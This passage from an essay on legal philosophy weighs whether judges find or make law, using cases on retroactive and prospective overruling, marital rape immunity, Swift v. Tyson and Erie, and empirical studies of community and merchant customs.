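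Beever's evidence includes *Calvin's Case* of 1608, which concerned the rights in England of a child born in Scotland after King James had inherited both crowns. Coke answered the charge that the judges were making law by saying that judges had no power to decide according to "that which they think to be fit". According to *Article III Lawmaking*, Beever reads Coke as agreeing that judicial lawmaking would be illegitimate but denying that he was doing it. The exchange shows that early judges took the distinction between finding and making law seriously enough to argue about it, though it doesn't show that Coke was right about his own decision.

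Zamulinski, who described an imaginary legal system in which judges literally discover the law, also relies on morality. Sachs quotes his phrase about judges' "ability to apprehend moral truths". Zamulinski had earlier written a book defending a form of ethical intuitionism, the view that people can know some moral truths without inferring them from anything else. If people have this ability, a society could tell its judges to use it and could treat what they perceive as law. His critics can accept this account of an imaginary society and still doubt that real judges perceive moral truths better than other people do.

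Allan (2025), in *Law, reason, and justice*, stays closer to how lawyers argue. He distinguishes the sources of law, such as statutes and precedents, from the body of law as a whole, which principles of justice also shape. He compares legal reasoning to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Past practice guides the judge but does not bind her irrevocably. For Allan, there is law to declare only because judges inquire into what justice requires. He thinks critics who say the declaratory theory must make law either unchangeable or unfairly retroactive have confused the law with its sources.

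If one of these moral defences is right, a sound precedent records a moral truth or a requirement of justice, which might differ from what lawyers or the public think. But a judge can write down only what she believes justice requires. If one judge sincerely finds that justice favours Pell and another that it favours Rudd, at least one of them is mistaken, and a reader cannot tell which from their judgments. Without some independent check, a reader of the law reports learns judges' moral views and has to trust that they are correct.

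William Brewbaker, an American law professor, thinks critics have wrongly attributed to Blackstone a belief in law hovering in the sky. But he argues that Blackstone's theory still fails, because it does not fit actual legal practice and because it depends on a distinction between legislatures making law and judges declaring it that Blackstone could not sustain. The first objection does not apply to Sachs, who makes no claim about existing courts, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what real precedents contain. The second is more general. If a ruling of the highest court changes people's rights just as a statute would, calling only the statute lawmaking looks arbitrary.

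### Beswick's attempt to reconcile the two views

Beswick, writing in December 2025, concedes that judges make law and defends the declaratory theory anyway. He compares Hart, Llewellyn and Dworkin with Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher who held that law has an inner morality, including requirements that rules be clear and stable. These four disagreed about a great deal. Beswick argues that they nevertheless shared six beliefs about common-law judging:

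1. Judges have some power to make law. Fuller compared the judge to a poet, who respects his native language while putting it to new uses.
2. That power has limits. Judges must give reasons, and they have to work with the legal materials that they inherit.
3. They use the power when the law is already unstable, for example because precedents conflict or other judges have criticised a rule.
4. Their rulings apply to the past, because the parties are arguing about something that has already happened.
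5. They do not make law in the way that legislators do. Fuller listed ten differences between statutes and case law.
6. They make law by recognising or clarifying what the law was.

Beswick uses the fifth belief to answer objections like Brewbaker's. A legislature can replace even a settled rule whenever it prefers another. A court has to wait for a dispute and can rule only on the points the dispute raises, and a later court may reinterpret what the first court said. Legislatures normally make rules for the future, whereas courts rule on past events. Fuller thought retroactive rulings were acceptable because judges have no practical alternative and the parties take part in the process, each knowing that the court's answer will settle their dispute.

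Beswick's version of the declaratory theory is mainly about time. A judge who overrules a precedent says what the law fairly was when the parties' dispute arose, as they ought to have understood it with the benefit of hindsight. She does not have to say, with Lord Reid, that the old rule was always wrong. This fixes a weakness in Blackstone's account, which did not allow for a decision that was right at first but later became outdated. When the Massachusetts court rejected its old rule about hired horses in 1871, it could have said that the rule was correct in 1849 but that the law had changed before the new dispute began.

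Beswick takes this approach from Lord Goff, an English law lord who defended the declaratory theory even though he thought it obvious that judges change the law. Goff compared the law to a kaleidoscopic mosaic whose tiny pieces judges keep forming and reforming. In *Kleinwort Benson v Lincoln City Council* (1998), he wrote that a judge states the law as it stood when the events happened as well as when the case is decided.

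Richard Tur, a long-standing critic of the theory, replied that when a court overrules an established doctrine there are plainly two rules, an old one and a new one. The court chooses to apply the new rule to past events. It could instead apply the new rule only to later events, a technique called prospective overruling. In what he calls a partial answer to Tur, Beswick says that a court's task is to do justice between the parties in front of it, and that influential jurists have taken the line between judging and legislating seriously.

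His account works better for overrulings that lawyers could see coming. The gatherer in our example marked her driftwood the winter before the highest court overruled *Marsh*. If judges and textbook writers had been attacking *Marsh* for years, a good lawyer would have warned her, and it makes sense to say that she should have understood the law to be doubtful. Llewellyn wanted judges to give such warnings when "a particular rotting tree of law" was about to fall. But if every lawyer considered *Marsh* safe, it is hard to see how she ought to have understood the law differently. Beswick says that courts rarely disturb settled rules, and that disputes reach them because people disagree about the law. Yet a man who has taken someone else's driftwood has a motive to dispute even a settled rule.

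A more basic worry is that Beswick has kept the name of the declaratory theory but given up its central claim. Hale denied that judicial decisions make law, whereas the first item on Beswick's list is that judges have lawmaking power. Beswick still keeps a demanding view of how judges should use that power, and Tur's opposition shows that this view has substance. But he agrees with Bentham and Austin that judges make law, and disagrees with Austin only about whether they do so as legislators.

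The agreement Beswick finds among the four writers is also weaker than it looks. He points out that they all describe judges as "recognising" something. But in the passage he quotes from Hart, the judge makes new law based on principles the legal system already recognises, while Dworkin wrote of what a judge recognises as law. Hart and Dworkin could use the same word and still disagree about whether the law contained the answer before the judge gave it. Beswick himself says he has not shown the declaratory theory to be true, only that its compatibility with rival theories is a reason not to dismiss it.

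On his account, precedent would mostly record lawyers' norms and the choices judges make when those norms are unstable. The judge uses statutes, earlier cases, scholarship and counsel's arguments to work out how the parties should have understood the law. Skilled lawyers can tell when a precedent is losing its authority, but people without good advice often can't. Beswick reports the realist reply that such people had no sound basis for relying on the precedent. Beachcombers' own beliefs about a stone on a pile of planks would affect the result only if a lawyer told the court about them and the judge thought them relevant.

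## What the dispute changes in court

In most lawsuits the result is the same whether the judge found the law or made it. The two theories can lead to different results when someone acted on an accepted view of the law that a court later rejected. Judges then have to decide what the law was when that person acted.

### Was the bank mistaken?

An interest-rate swap is in effect a bet on interest rates. Two parties agree on an imaginary loan. One promises to pay interest on it at a fixed rate and the other at a rate that follows the market, and whoever owes more pays the difference. In the early 1980s a bank made swaps with four English councils and paid them £811,208 in all. In 1991 the House of Lords held that councils had no legal power to make swaps, which meant that the contracts were void and the bank had never owed the money.

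The bank got back the £388,114 it had paid in the six years before it sued. Its claim for the other £423,094 was too late unless it could rely on a statute that starts the six years only when someone who paid by mistake could have discovered the mistake. But since 1802 English courts had refused to return money paid because of a mistake about the law rather than the facts. The councils also argued that there had been no mistake, because everyone involved had thought the swaps were valid.

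In *Kleinwort Benson Ltd. v. Lincoln City Council et al* (1998), the majority of the House of Lords abolished the 1802 rule and decided for the bank by three votes to two. Lord Goff thought the bank had plainly been mistaken, because it had believed it was bound to pay and, under the law as the courts now declared it to have been, it was not. He called the old declaratory theory a fiction but considered the retroactive effect of judgments inevitable, and he thought an exception for payments made on a settled view of the law would be inconsistent with that effect. Parliament can change the law from a chosen date and protect old transactions, but he thought judges could not.

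Lord Browne-Wilkinson, dissenting, accepted that the 1991 decision applied to the old contracts. But he thought whether a payer was mistaken depends on his state of mind when he paid, and that "retrospection cannot falsify history". He imagined a man who pays money in 1990 because a 1930 Court of Appeal decision requires it. In 1997 the House of Lords overrules that decision. Lord Browne-Wilkinson thought it artificial to say the man had been mistaken in 1990, since his lawyer had correctly told him what the courts then held.

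The swaps were an easier case than this one. No court had ruled that councils could make them, and the 1991 decision interpreted a statute, so even Austin could have said that everyone had misread it. The two theories differ about the man who relied on the 1930 decision. If that decision was only evidence of the law, it misled him, but if it was the law until 1997, he made no mistake. The dissent describes his situation more naturally, and the bank had conceded that a payment in line with a clear precedent is not a mistake. The majority's answer has the advantage of treating him like a debtor who delayed paying until 1997 and then owed nothing.

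It also puts old transactions at risk. In Lord Browne-Wilkinson's example, the six years would not begin until 1997, so people could reopen payments from decades earlier. Beswick (2020), in *Retroactive Adjudication*, mentions £55 billion of British tax revenue that was thought to be at stake after courts found tax provisions incompatible with European Union law. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court reduced the risk in a case of that kind. It held, by four votes to three, that the time limit starts once the payer could reasonably have discovered a worthwhile claim, even if no court has yet confirmed it.

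Retroactive effect can also make someone liable for obeying the courts. A prison governor calculated a woman's release date using a method that several court decisions had laid down. A later decision rejected the method, so he had held her 59 days too long, and she sued for false imprisonment. Lord Woolf, in the Court of Appeal, found the result "highly artificial" but ruled for her, and the House of Lords upheld the award in 2000. The governor had done nothing wrong, but if he had won, she would have had no compensation for her unlawful detention.

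### Changing the law only for the future

A court could avoid some of these results by prospective overruling, which applies a new rule only to later events. The highest court in the driftwood country might announce that from now on nobody owns driftwood until they have taken it off the beach, but let the gatherer who marked her pile last winter keep it. A court that thinks it makes law can choose whether to do this. On Blackstone's theory it makes little sense, because if *Marsh* misstated the law, there is no reason to apply the misstatement again.

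Montana's highest court rejected one of its own precedents on railway freight charges but applied it one last time, against the railway in the case. In 1932 Cardozo, by then on the US Supreme Court, held that the federal Constitution allowed this. He thought a state's choice about whether to limit a new ruling to future cases might depend on its judges' philosophy of law.

The Supreme Court faced the same choice in a burglary case. Louisiana police arrested a man named Linkletter, took his keys, and searched his home and business without a warrant. His conviction became final in 1960. The next year the Court held in *Mapp v. Ohio* that state courts may not use evidence from illegal searches. It reversed Mapp's conviction, although her home had been searched before Linkletter's. Linkletter asked for the same treatment.

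In *Linkletter v. Walker* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), which barred state courts from using illegally seized evidence, applied to convictions that were already final. Justice Clark described the question as a disagreement between Blackstone and Austin. On Blackstone's view, the earlier decision that had let state courts use such evidence had failed to discover the law and had never been law. On the view Clark attributed to Austin, that decision had legal force until the Court overruled it, and cases that had ended under it should not be reopened. Clark held that the Constitution neither required nor prohibited retroactive effect. He let Linkletter's conviction stand because the *Mapp* rule existed mainly to enforce the limits on police searches, and he thought reopening old convictions would not help to do that.

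Later cases turned this into a test. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Desist v. United States* (1969) lists three considerations: the purpose of the new rule, how much the police had relied on the old one, and how applying the new rule retroactively would affect the administration of justice. The test let the Court apply a new rule to the defendant who had won it while denying it to others whose appeals were waiting. In 1971 Justice John Marshall Harlan compared this to fishing one case out of the stream and letting similar cases flow by.

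In *Griffith v. Kentucky* (1987), the Court accepted Harlan's objection. Griffith's appeal was still open when the Court made it easier for defendants to challenge prosecutors who removed Black people from juries. The Court held that a new rule for criminal trials applies to every case that is not yet final, because a court decides cases rather than legislating and should treat defendants in the same position alike. But since 1989 it has mostly refused to apply new procedural rules to final convictions, so Linkletter would probably lose today as well. He would lose because cases need to come to an end, a reason someone can accept without agreeing with Austin.

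The question also arose in civil law, over tax refunds. In 1989 the Supreme Court found it unlawful for Michigan to tax the pensions of retired federal employees but not those of its own. Virginia had a similar scheme, and when 421 federal retirees asked for refunds, its courts refused because the 1989 decision had been hard to foresee. The Supreme Court reversed, according to FindLaw's text of *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993). It held that once it applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, other courts must apply that rule in all open cases, whenever the events took place. The states had estimated their total liability at more than $1.8 billion, but the Court left Virginia some choice about the remedy.

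Justice Scalia agreed and attacked prospective overruling as "the handmaid of judicial activism, and the born enemy of stare decisis", the doctrine that courts should stand by precedent. He quoted Blackstone and argued that American judges had long understood their job as saying what the law is, not what it shall be. He also made a practical argument, as Justice Hugo Black had in 1961, that judges will hesitate to announce a new rule if they know it will upset past transactions, and that prospective overruling removes this restraint.

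Scalia associated the practice with the heyday of legal realism, but that history is a little too simple, because Clark had found much earlier examples. In 1848 an Ohio court held that the legislature had no power to grant divorces but let stand those it had already granted. An Iowa city issued railway bonds when the state's courts considered such bonds lawful. Those courts later ruled otherwise, but in 1863 the US Supreme Court enforced the city's bonds anyway.

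Kennedy disagreed with Scalia in *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation*. He thought prospective overruling could show respect for precedent, because it spared people who had justifiably relied on the old law. Both justices may be right about some judges. A judge who worries about upsetting past dealings may leave a bad rule alone, as Scalia hoped, but she may also strain to distinguish it, which makes the law harder to follow.

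### Britain and Canada

Lord Goff wrote in 1998 that prospective overruling had no place in the English legal system. Seven years later, in *Spectrum Plus*, the House of Lords was less sure. A bank had lent money to a company in return for a right over the debts that customers owed the company. If this right was a "fixed charge", the bank would be paid before the tax authorities when the company failed. A High Court judge had accepted similar wording as a fixed charge in the late 1970s, and banks had used it ever since. The House of Lords overruled his decision. The bank had asked that any such ruling apply only to future loans.

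The Lords refused to overrule prospectively, but Lord Nicholls did not rule out doing so in an exceptional case where the ordinary approach would have gravely unfair consequences. The bank's case was not exceptional enough, because the bank had relied on a single trial judge's ruling, which any higher court could have rejected.

Canada treats its constitution differently from its common law. In *Canada v. Hislop* (2007), people whose same-sex partners had died claimed survivors' pensions. Parliament had extended these pensions to same-sex couples in 2000, but only where the partner had died in 1998 or later. The Supreme Court of Canada struck down the cut-off date but refused to order payments back to the date of each death. The majority said that Blackstone's approach is suitable when a court declares law that already existed. When a court substantially changes constitutional law, it may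 limit the change's effect on the past after considering fairness to the claimants, the legislature's role in spending public money, and how far the government relied on the old law in good faith. The court had changed its position on same-sex couples during the 1990s, so the government had some basis for relying on the old law.

In a contract case seven years before *Hislop*, the same court had said that only the legislature can limit a change in the common law to the future. *Aphria v. Canada Life* raises the question again. The tenant gave up its commercial lease early, but the landlord refused to accept this and claimed the rent. People who sue for breach of contract must usually take reasonable steps to limit their losses, which for a landlord could mean finding another tenant. A remark in a 1971 Supreme Court case suggested that a landlord could instead do nothing and collect the full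 rent. According to York University's *Appeal Watch* (2025), the Ontario Court of Appeal followed that case, and the Supreme Court agreed in June 2025 to hear the tenant's appeal.

In York University's *Aphria Inc. v. Canada Life Assurance Co*, Beswick describes the February 2026 hearing. Each side insisted that it was defending the existing law and its opponent wanted to change it. Justice Jamal asked the tenant's lawyer why he did not simply ask the court to overturn its precedent. The lawyer answered that the court's tradition was to build on precedents, and that later contract cases had already weakened the 1971 remark. Neither side wanted prospective overruling, which he said "would be the death of the common law".

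A lawyer also has a tactical reason to talk this way. If he admits that he wants new law, the judges may leave the matter to Parliament, and if they made the new rule prospective, his client would still have to pay the rent. The court had not ruled by July, when Glover, Asadi and colleagues (2026) wrote about the case in *Supreme Court of Canada could turn commercial leasing on its head*. If the tenant wins and the ruling applies retroactively, as rulings ordinarily do, landlords elsewhere in Canada who left premises empty in reliance on the old rule could recover less rent.

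Australia's highest court has gone further than Britain's or Canada's. It regards prospective overruling as inconsistent with judicial power, because a court would keep enforcing a rule that it had admitted was not the law.

### New crimes and old ones

Retroactive law is most troubling when it can send someone to prison. In 1989 an Englishwoman left her husband and went to live with her parents. A few weeks later he forced his way into their house and tried to rape her. His defence relied on Hale, the chief justice who wrote that judicial decisions are only evidence of the law. In a book published in 1736, long after his death, Hale had said that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, because she had consented by marrying him and could not withdraw her consent.

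The House of Lords unanimously upheld the husband's conviction in *R v R* (1991). Lord Keith said that the common law can evolve as society changes, and that in modern times no reasonable person could accept Hale's proposition. The Court of Appeal had said that it was removing "a common law fiction which has become anachronistic and offensive", not creating an offence.

Blackstone would have recognised this way of overruling an unjust precedent. But the immunity had real consequences for women. In 1954 an English judge relied on it to rule that a man could not be guilty of raping his wife, even though she had left him and asked for a divorce. Other judges had made exceptions, for example where a court had already ordered the couple to separate. A lawyer advising the husband in 1989 could have told him that the immunity was shrinking, but not that it was gone.

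He and another husband challenged their convictions in the European Court of Human Rights under Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids convicting anyone for something that was not a crime when they did it. In 1995 the court unanimously rejected both claims. It held that judges may gradually clarify criminal law if the development is consistent with the essence of the offence and people could reasonably have foreseen it. The court thought the exceptions had made the end of the immunity foreseeable. It added that rape is so plainly degrading that convicting the men could not conflict with the purpose of Article 7.

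The second reason is easier to accept than the first. The husbands may not have expected the law to treat what they did as rape, but they would hardly have been surprised to learn that it was terrible. If the judges found anything in these cases, it was partly a moral principle. The argument from foreseeability gets weaker the older the events are. In 2004 the Court of Appeal upheld a man's conviction for raping his wife in 1970, more than twenty years before *R v R*.

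Scotland's highest criminal court, the High Court of Justiciary, has claimed a wider power to punish conduct that was obviously criminal in nature, even if nobody had ever been prosecuted for it. Lawyers call this the declaratory power, a name that implies the crime already existed and the court only declared it. In 1838 the court used the idea to convict a man named Greenhuff of keeping a public gaming house. Lord Cockburn dissented because he thought only Parliament should create new crimes, though he agreed that someone can commit an old crime in a new way.

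His distinction has lasted better than the majority's view. In 1983, the High Court allowed the prosecution of two Glasgow shopkeepers for selling glue-sniffing kits to children, reasoning that Scots law had long punished people who deliberately caused real injury to others. A few years later it refused to make it a crime to dishonestly copy an employer's confidential information, and left that to Parliament. England's highest court had already rejected, in 1972, any general power for judges to create offences. Article 7 now makes a truly new use of the Scottish power hard to defend, because the accused could argue that it was unforeseeable.

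Cockburn's distinction doesn't settle every case. Whether selling a glue-sniffing kit is a new crime or an old one committed in a new way depends on how broadly the judge describes the old crime. Llewellyn pointed out the same difficulty in reading any precedent.

### May federal courts find a general law?

The argument over whether judges find law has also affected which courts get to state it. Each American state has its own courts and common law, and federal courts hear some disputes between citizens of different states. An act of 1789 required federal judges to follow "the laws of the several states" in such trials where those laws applied. It did not specify whether they included state court decisions.

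In *Swift v. Tyson* (1842), a man in New York had signed a bill of exchange to buy land that the sellers did not own. The bill was a written promise of payment that could pass from hand to hand like money. The sellers used it to pay a debt to Swift, who then demanded the money from the man who had signed it. New York's courts seemed to hold that someone who took a bill for an old debt was not protected if it had been obtained by fraud. Justice Joseph Story refused to follow them, writing that court decisions are "only evidence of what the laws are". He reasoned that the law of commercial paper was common to trading nations, so a federal court could study it for itself, and he concluded that Swift was protected.

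Story's argument is reasonable if merchants in New York, Boston and London shared a practice. But federal courts later applied general law to ordinary accidents and many other matters, and where they disagreed with state courts, the result could depend on which court heard the case.

Brown and Yellow, a taxi company in Kentucky, took advantage of this. It had a contract giving it the sole right to pick up passengers at a railway station, but Kentucky's courts would not have enforced the contract. Its owners dissolved the company and formed a new one in Tennessee, which sued its Kentucky rival in federal court as a citizen of another state. The new company won in the Supreme Court in 1928, in *Black and White Taxicab v. Brown and Yellow Taxicab*.

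Holmes dissented because he thought the decision depended on the false idea of a "transcendental body of law outside of any particular State". He argued that the common law in force in Kentucky was Kentucky's own law, and that Kentucky could let its courts have the last word on it. As in his dissent about the dock worker, he assumed that law must have a definite authority behind it.

The Court adopted his view ten years later, in *Erie v. Tompkins* (1938). Harry Tompkins was walking beside a railway line in Pennsylvania when something sticking out of a passing train, probably a door, hit him, and he lost an arm. The railway argued that under Pennsylvania law he was a trespasser to whom it owed almost no duty of care. Under general law it owed him ordinary care, and a federal jury awarded him $30,000. Writing for the Court, Justice Louis Brandeis declared that "there is no federal general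 common law". He argued that *Swift* had misread the act of 1789 and had led to unequal treatment, as the taxi case showed. He also held that federal judges had no constitutional power to make common-law rules for a state.

The argument about unequal treatment does not depend on any theory of law. Even if federal judges found the general law accurately, it would still be unfair for the taxi company to escape Kentucky's rule by reincorporating in Tennessee. The constitutional argument is more vulnerable, because federal judges who only found existing law would not be making rules for Pennsylvania. Brandeis therefore needed Holmes's view that a state court's common-law rulings are acts of the state's own authority.

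Anyone who accepts Sachs's defence of finding law can doubt that part of *Erie* without wanting to bring *Swift* back. American lawyers now generally treat a state's highest court as the authority on the state's common law. If law rests on lawyers' practice, as Sachs assumes, a federal judge who ignored that court would misstate the practice.

General law has also survived in places. On the day it decided *Erie*, the Supreme Court held that federal common law governed how states share the water of a river, and federal judges still develop the law of shipping. *Article III Lawmaking* reports that some scholars regard such lawmaking as a necessary exception to the separation of powers. Georgia's courts still apply the common law as they themselves understand it when another state has no statute on a question. The Georgia Supreme Court confirmed this rule in 2017, in a suit by an Alabama woman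 against a Georgia hospital.

Law professors have recently taken a new interest in general law. In *The Persistence of General Law* (2006), Caleb Nelson showed that federal courts still draw many rules from the common practice of the states, for instance when a federal statute uses a term from contract law without defining it. In *The Fourth Amendment and General Law* (2023), Danielle D'Onfro and Daniel Epps proposed that courts use general law to decide which police searches are unconstitutional. Roughly, a court would ask whether a private person who did the same thing would violate someone's rights. In *General Law and the Fourteenth Amendment* (2024), William Baude, Jud Campbell and Sachs argued that the amendment was meant to protect rights that Americans already had under general law, not to create new federal ones.

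These proposals depend on judges being able to tell what the general law is. A judge can count the states when nearly all of them agree, but when they are divided she has to decide which have the better rule, and her critics will say that she is choosing the rule herself. A historical claim about what people in 1868 thought the amendment protected could be correct even if modern judges cannot apply general law reliably.

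### Why judges keep the practice

Neither side in *Erie* had asked the Court to overrule *Swift*. The Court did so anyway, on the theory that judges make law, and applied its new rule to an accident that had happened four years earlier. If *Swift* had been the governing rule for 96 years, it was still the rule when the train hit Tompkins, yet he lost his $30,000 award.

Many judges have held the same two positions, that judges make law and that their decisions apply retroactively. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that judges had rejected the myth that they only discover law, but that their decisions still had the retroactive effect that came from that myth. Holmes, who did much to discredit the idea that judges find law, wrote in 1910 that judicial decisions "have had retrospective operation for near a thousand years". In a lecture reproduced in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024), Scalia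 said that English judges had created almost all of contract law. Yet in a 1991 opinion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judges Make Law, But* (2024), he wrote that judges make law "as though they were 'finding' it". Two liberal justices, Thurgood Marshall and Harry Blackmun, joined that opinion.

Judges can think, like Lord Goff, that the historical declaratory theory was a fiction and still have good reasons to give their decisions retroactive effect. If a litigant persuades them that a rule is bad and they change it only for other people, she has paid for the lawsuit and got nothing, and the next person may not bother to sue. If they make an exception for her alone, they treat her better than others in the same position. Retroactive effect also discourages judges from changing the law too freely, as Black and Scalia argued.

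The reasons don't justify everything that courts have done under the declaratory theory. They explain why the bank in *Kleinwort Benson* should get the benefit of the 1991 ruling on swaps, but not why a person who followed a binding precedent was "mistaken" on the day he did so. They also only weakly justify applying a new ruling to someone facing prison, because treating him the same as other defendants doesn't make up for the lack of warning.

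Judges can justify applying their rulings retroactively without the declaratory theory, so retroactive rulings are weak evidence that judges find the law rather than make it. In *Kleinwort Benson*, the majority abolished a rule that English courts had followed for nearly two hundred years and applied the change retroactively.

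## How accurately courts have reported community norms

Researchers can test whether judges find a community's norms by comparing a court's account of them with outside evidence. Such evidence is scarce, but in a few areas researchers have interviewed the people concerned, read their trade associations' records or polled the public.

### Whales and tugboats

Fin-back whales used to come into Massachusetts Bay each spring, and crews from Provincetown, on Cape Cod, hunted them in open boats. A fin-back swims too fast for a harpoon and line, so the crews shot it with bomb-lances. Each crew marked its own lances so people could tell who had killed the whale. The dead whale sank and came up again one to three days later, sometimes miles away. Anyone who found it on a beach usually sent word to Provincetown. The owner came for the blubber, and the finder got a small reward.

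In April 1880 a man named Ellis found a fin-back whale on the beach at Brewster, seventeen miles from where a whaler had killed it three days earlier. Ellis sold it at auction without sending word, and the buyer boiled down the blubber for oil. The whaler sued the buyer. Judge Nelson, in *Ghen v. Rich* (1881), upheld the local practice and awarded the whaler $71.05, the value of the oil less costs.

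Like Marsh with her driftwood, the whaler had left his whale where someone else could take it. Nelson relied on the practice on Cape Cod. He wrote that nobody had disputed the whalers' right before, and that the practice had the acquiescence of "a whole community interested to dispute it". This is good evidence of a norm, because people who found whales on beaches usually followed the practice even though they could have made more money by ignoring it.

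Nelson took the content of the rule, including the finder's reward, from the people who lived by it. He also thought the practice reasonable, since nobody would hunt fin-backs if any chance finder could keep them, and he suspected that the common law would have given the same answer without the custom.

The courts did not accept every custom that whalers alleged. In *Bartlett et al. v. Budd et al*, a crew had taken a whale that another ship had killed and anchored overnight. They claimed that, by custom, a drifting whale belonged to its finder unless the first ship claimed it before the finder began cutting. The judge ruled that they had not proved this custom, and doubted that it would be valid even if proved, because it invited fraud. In *Swift v. Gifford*, the same judge accepted a custom among Arctic whalers that a whale belonged to the ship whose harpoon struck it first, even if the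 line had come loose from the boat. A witness in an earlier case had traced that custom back to the first years of the nineteenth century.

A court gave less weight to an industry's custom in a case about two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*. In March 1928 each was towing three coal barges up the east coast of the United States when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast that would have led a careful captain to seek harbour. Neither captain heard it, because the only radios on board were the captains' personal sets, which did not work. The tugs' owner argued that the industry had not generally adopted radios.

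Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts ultimately decide what is required. Hand was judging the tug owners' norm rather than reporting it, so someone who read his ruling as a record of how tug owners behaved would conclude the opposite of what they did.

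Hand did not need his remark about a whole calling to decide the case, because he also found that there was no custom either way. The trial judge had found that carrying a radio was almost universal on coastal tugs. From the same testimony, Hand thought it unfair to call this a general custom, because only one line supplied sets and the others left that to their crews.

The two industries also differed in who bore the losses from their customs. A Provincetown whaler might lose a whale one week and find another crew's the next, so he had reason to want a rule that was fair to both sides. A tug owner who went without a radio saved the price of a set, while the owners of the barges and coal bore much of the risk. Courts have less reason to defer to a custom when outsiders bear the losses it causes.

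### Cattle in Shasta County

Hand at least had evidence about what tug owners did, whereas judges in Shasta County, California, seldom heard how neighbours there dealt with stray cattle. Most of the county's rural land was "open range", where owners were generally not liable for damage their cattle did after wandering onto unfenced land. In "closed range" they were liable even if they had been careful. The county's elected board could close the range in any area, and had done so dozens of times since 1945.

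In *Of Coase and Cattle*, Ellickson (1986) reports going there to see whether the change in the law made a difference. He conducted seventy-three interviews, most of them in the summer of 1982. Twenty-eight were with landowners: eleven ranchers, four farmers and thirteen owners of small "ranchettes". Fifty were with specialists, such as judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials. Some people belonged to both groups. He also checked court files and aerial photographs.

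He found that residents settled disputes by their own norms rather than the law. *Order without Lawyers*, a review of his later book on the subject, quotes his description of a general expectation "that ranchers are responsible for their animals". Residents applied this norm even in open range, where the law usually favoured the cattle owner.

Ellickson asked twenty-five landowners which kind of range they lived in, and twenty-one answered correctly. The landowners were also roughly right that cattlemen "have the rights" in open range, but they still expected a good neighbour to take responsibility, so that expectation did not come from misunderstanding the law. Judges, lawyers and adjusters knew less, and tended to think that an owner in closed range was liable only if he had been careless. One of the four adjusters thought the whole county was closed range, and a lawyer who raised livestock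 as a sideline was wrong about which kind of range his own land was in.

Ellickson acknowledged that his sample was small and not random, and that the landowners in it were probably older, richer and more active in local affairs than their neighbours. A political fight over closing the range had also made many of them unusually alert to the law. This may have inflated their scores on the legal questions, but it makes the main finding more striking, because even these people did not use the law to settle their disputes.

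Ellickson's interviews show that a common-law rule can fit a community's norms better than a law passed by an elected legislature. The old English rule made an owner pay for the damage his straying cattle did, whether or not he had been careless, and this is close to what Shasta residents expected of one another. The state legislature adopted an open-range rule in 1850, and when it restored the English rule for most of California in 1915, it left out Shasta and five other northern counties. The match between the English rule and the residents' norm may be a coincidence, and the interviews cannot show where medieval judges got their rule.

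Even a court that stated the right rule would have missed much of the practice. Residents believed in living and letting live. They put up with minor damage and kept rough mental accounts of who owed whom a favour, so that a lost patch of grass might balance help with a fence. When an animal kept straying, they sometimes dealt with the problem themselves in ways the law did not allow. They hardly ever involved the authorities. The county's animal control office impounded one cow or bull in three years, and that was near the office's own shelter. A judge who knew only the cases that reached court would have seen just the few quarrels that these informal methods had failed to settle.

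### Do merchants have customs for courts to find?

Merchants' customs ought to be easier for courts to find, because merchants deal with one another repeatedly and often have good reasons to agree on standard practices. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted for sales of goods, courts use trade customs to interpret contracts and fill gaps. The legal realist Llewellyn was the Code's chief drafter. The Code requires only that people in the trade observe a practice regularly enough that a trader could expect it to apply to the deal, whereas Blackstone required local customs to be immemorial.

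In a 1996 study of the grain and feed trade, the American law professor Lisa Bernstein examined the traders' own arbitration system. In everyday business, a grain dealer might accept a late delivery or agree to change a price. But the trade's arbitrators, who knew the business well, kept closely to the written contract and the trade association's rules. Bernstein argued that traders follow some norms while they hope to keep doing business together, but want a tribunal to apply different ones once the relationship has broken down. She found a similar preference for written rules in the cotton trade, which also has its own arbitrators.

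If she is right, a court can observe merchants accurately and still get their norms wrong. Suppose a buyer has accepted late deliveries for years. A judge could conclude that the trade allows late delivery and hold the buyer to that rule. But the buyer may have seen each acceptance as a favour that he could stop granting if the seller cheated him.

In a 1999 article Bernstein questioned whether the customs exist. She read the records of trade associations that had tried to write down their members' customs in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The members often disagreed about them, even on common trade terms, and practices varied from place to place. The records may overstate the disagreement, because a trade association is most likely to write a rule where its members have been quarrelling. So they don't prove that merchants rarely have customs, but courts can't assume that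 a general custom exists just because the parties are in the same trade.

In *Custom in the Courts*, Bernstein (2015) studied the trade-custom cases that judges decided under the Code from 1970 to 2007. She concluded that the assumptions behind the Code's approach were highly questionable. Courts relied less often on surveys or independent experts than on what the parties and their own employees said the custom was, even though the parties had a stake in the outcome.

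Defenders of merchant custom often claim that medieval merchants from many countries followed a single body of unwritten commercial law, which courts later absorbed. Kadens (2012), in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant*, argues that this uniform custom could not have existed and that merchants did not need it. Customs usually changed when merchants carried them from one town to another. The most widespread parts of commercial law came from contracts and statutes, and brokers helped foreign merchants deal with local customs. Kadens (2015), in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, tested the claim against evidence of how medieval trade worked and found little room for a specialised law of merchants.

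Some economists still defend the story. *One More Time With Feeling* rejects the claim that merchant law is a myth, as part of an argument that international trade can flourish without formal government. But it sets out to refute the claim that merchant law plays little part in resolving modern international disputes. Traders could use private arbitration widely today even if medieval merchants had no uniform custom. Kadens does not deny that merchants had local customs, so even if she is right, an English court could have reported the practice of London merchants accurately. Her work does weaken the case for treating a widely shared commercial rule as proof of a widely shared custom.

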